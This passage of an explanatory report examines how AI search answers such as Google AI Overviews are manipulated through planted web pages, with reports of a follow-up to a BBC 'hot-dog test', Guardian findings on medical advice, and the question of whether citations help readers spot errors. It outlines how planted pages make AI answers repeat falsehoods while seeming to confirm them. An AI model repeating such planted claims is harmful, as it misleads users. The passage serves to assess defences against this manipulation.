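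The policy states what Google may do but gives no figures on how often it succeeds. Reports of a BBC follow-up to the hot-dog test suggest that manipulation continued. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи* reports that people were still using the same techniques, and 24 Канал's *AI-чатботы легко обмануть* says that researchers had managed similar manipulations after the policy change. These examples show that the policy has not stopped manipulation, but not whether manipulation has become rarer.

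Some products also seem to have changed. According to India TV's summary of the BBC's reporting, researchers noticed that chatbots sometimes add warnings, mark answers as uncertain or skip questionable sites. These observations come without measurements, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their defences to the BBC.

A warning can also be easy to miss. A Guardian investigation, described in HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol*, found that the general warning on medical AI Overviews appeared only after the user clicked "Show more", and then at the end, in smaller and lighter type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often advise people to seek medical help when appropriate.

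### Do citations help users notice errors?

Citations let readers check an answer, but the cited source may be false, or it may be reliable but not support the answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) therefore treats the quality of a source and the answer's fidelity to it as separate questions.

A planted page is particularly hard to catch by checking an answer's citations, because the page seems to confirm the answer. The reader would have to judge the site itself or look for an independent source. The citations may also leave out the page that misled the model.

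An AI answer can link to a reputable source and still be wrong. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK told the Guardian that a Google AI Overview's advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" for patients with pancreatic cancer. Google said many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots but, as far as it could tell, linked to well-known, reputable sources. If both are right, readers who trusted the answer because they recognised the source would have been misled.

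These cases show what readers could discover by following a citation, but not how many readers follow one or notice the error. To measure that, researchers would have to give people the same false answers with and without citations and compare how many they caught.
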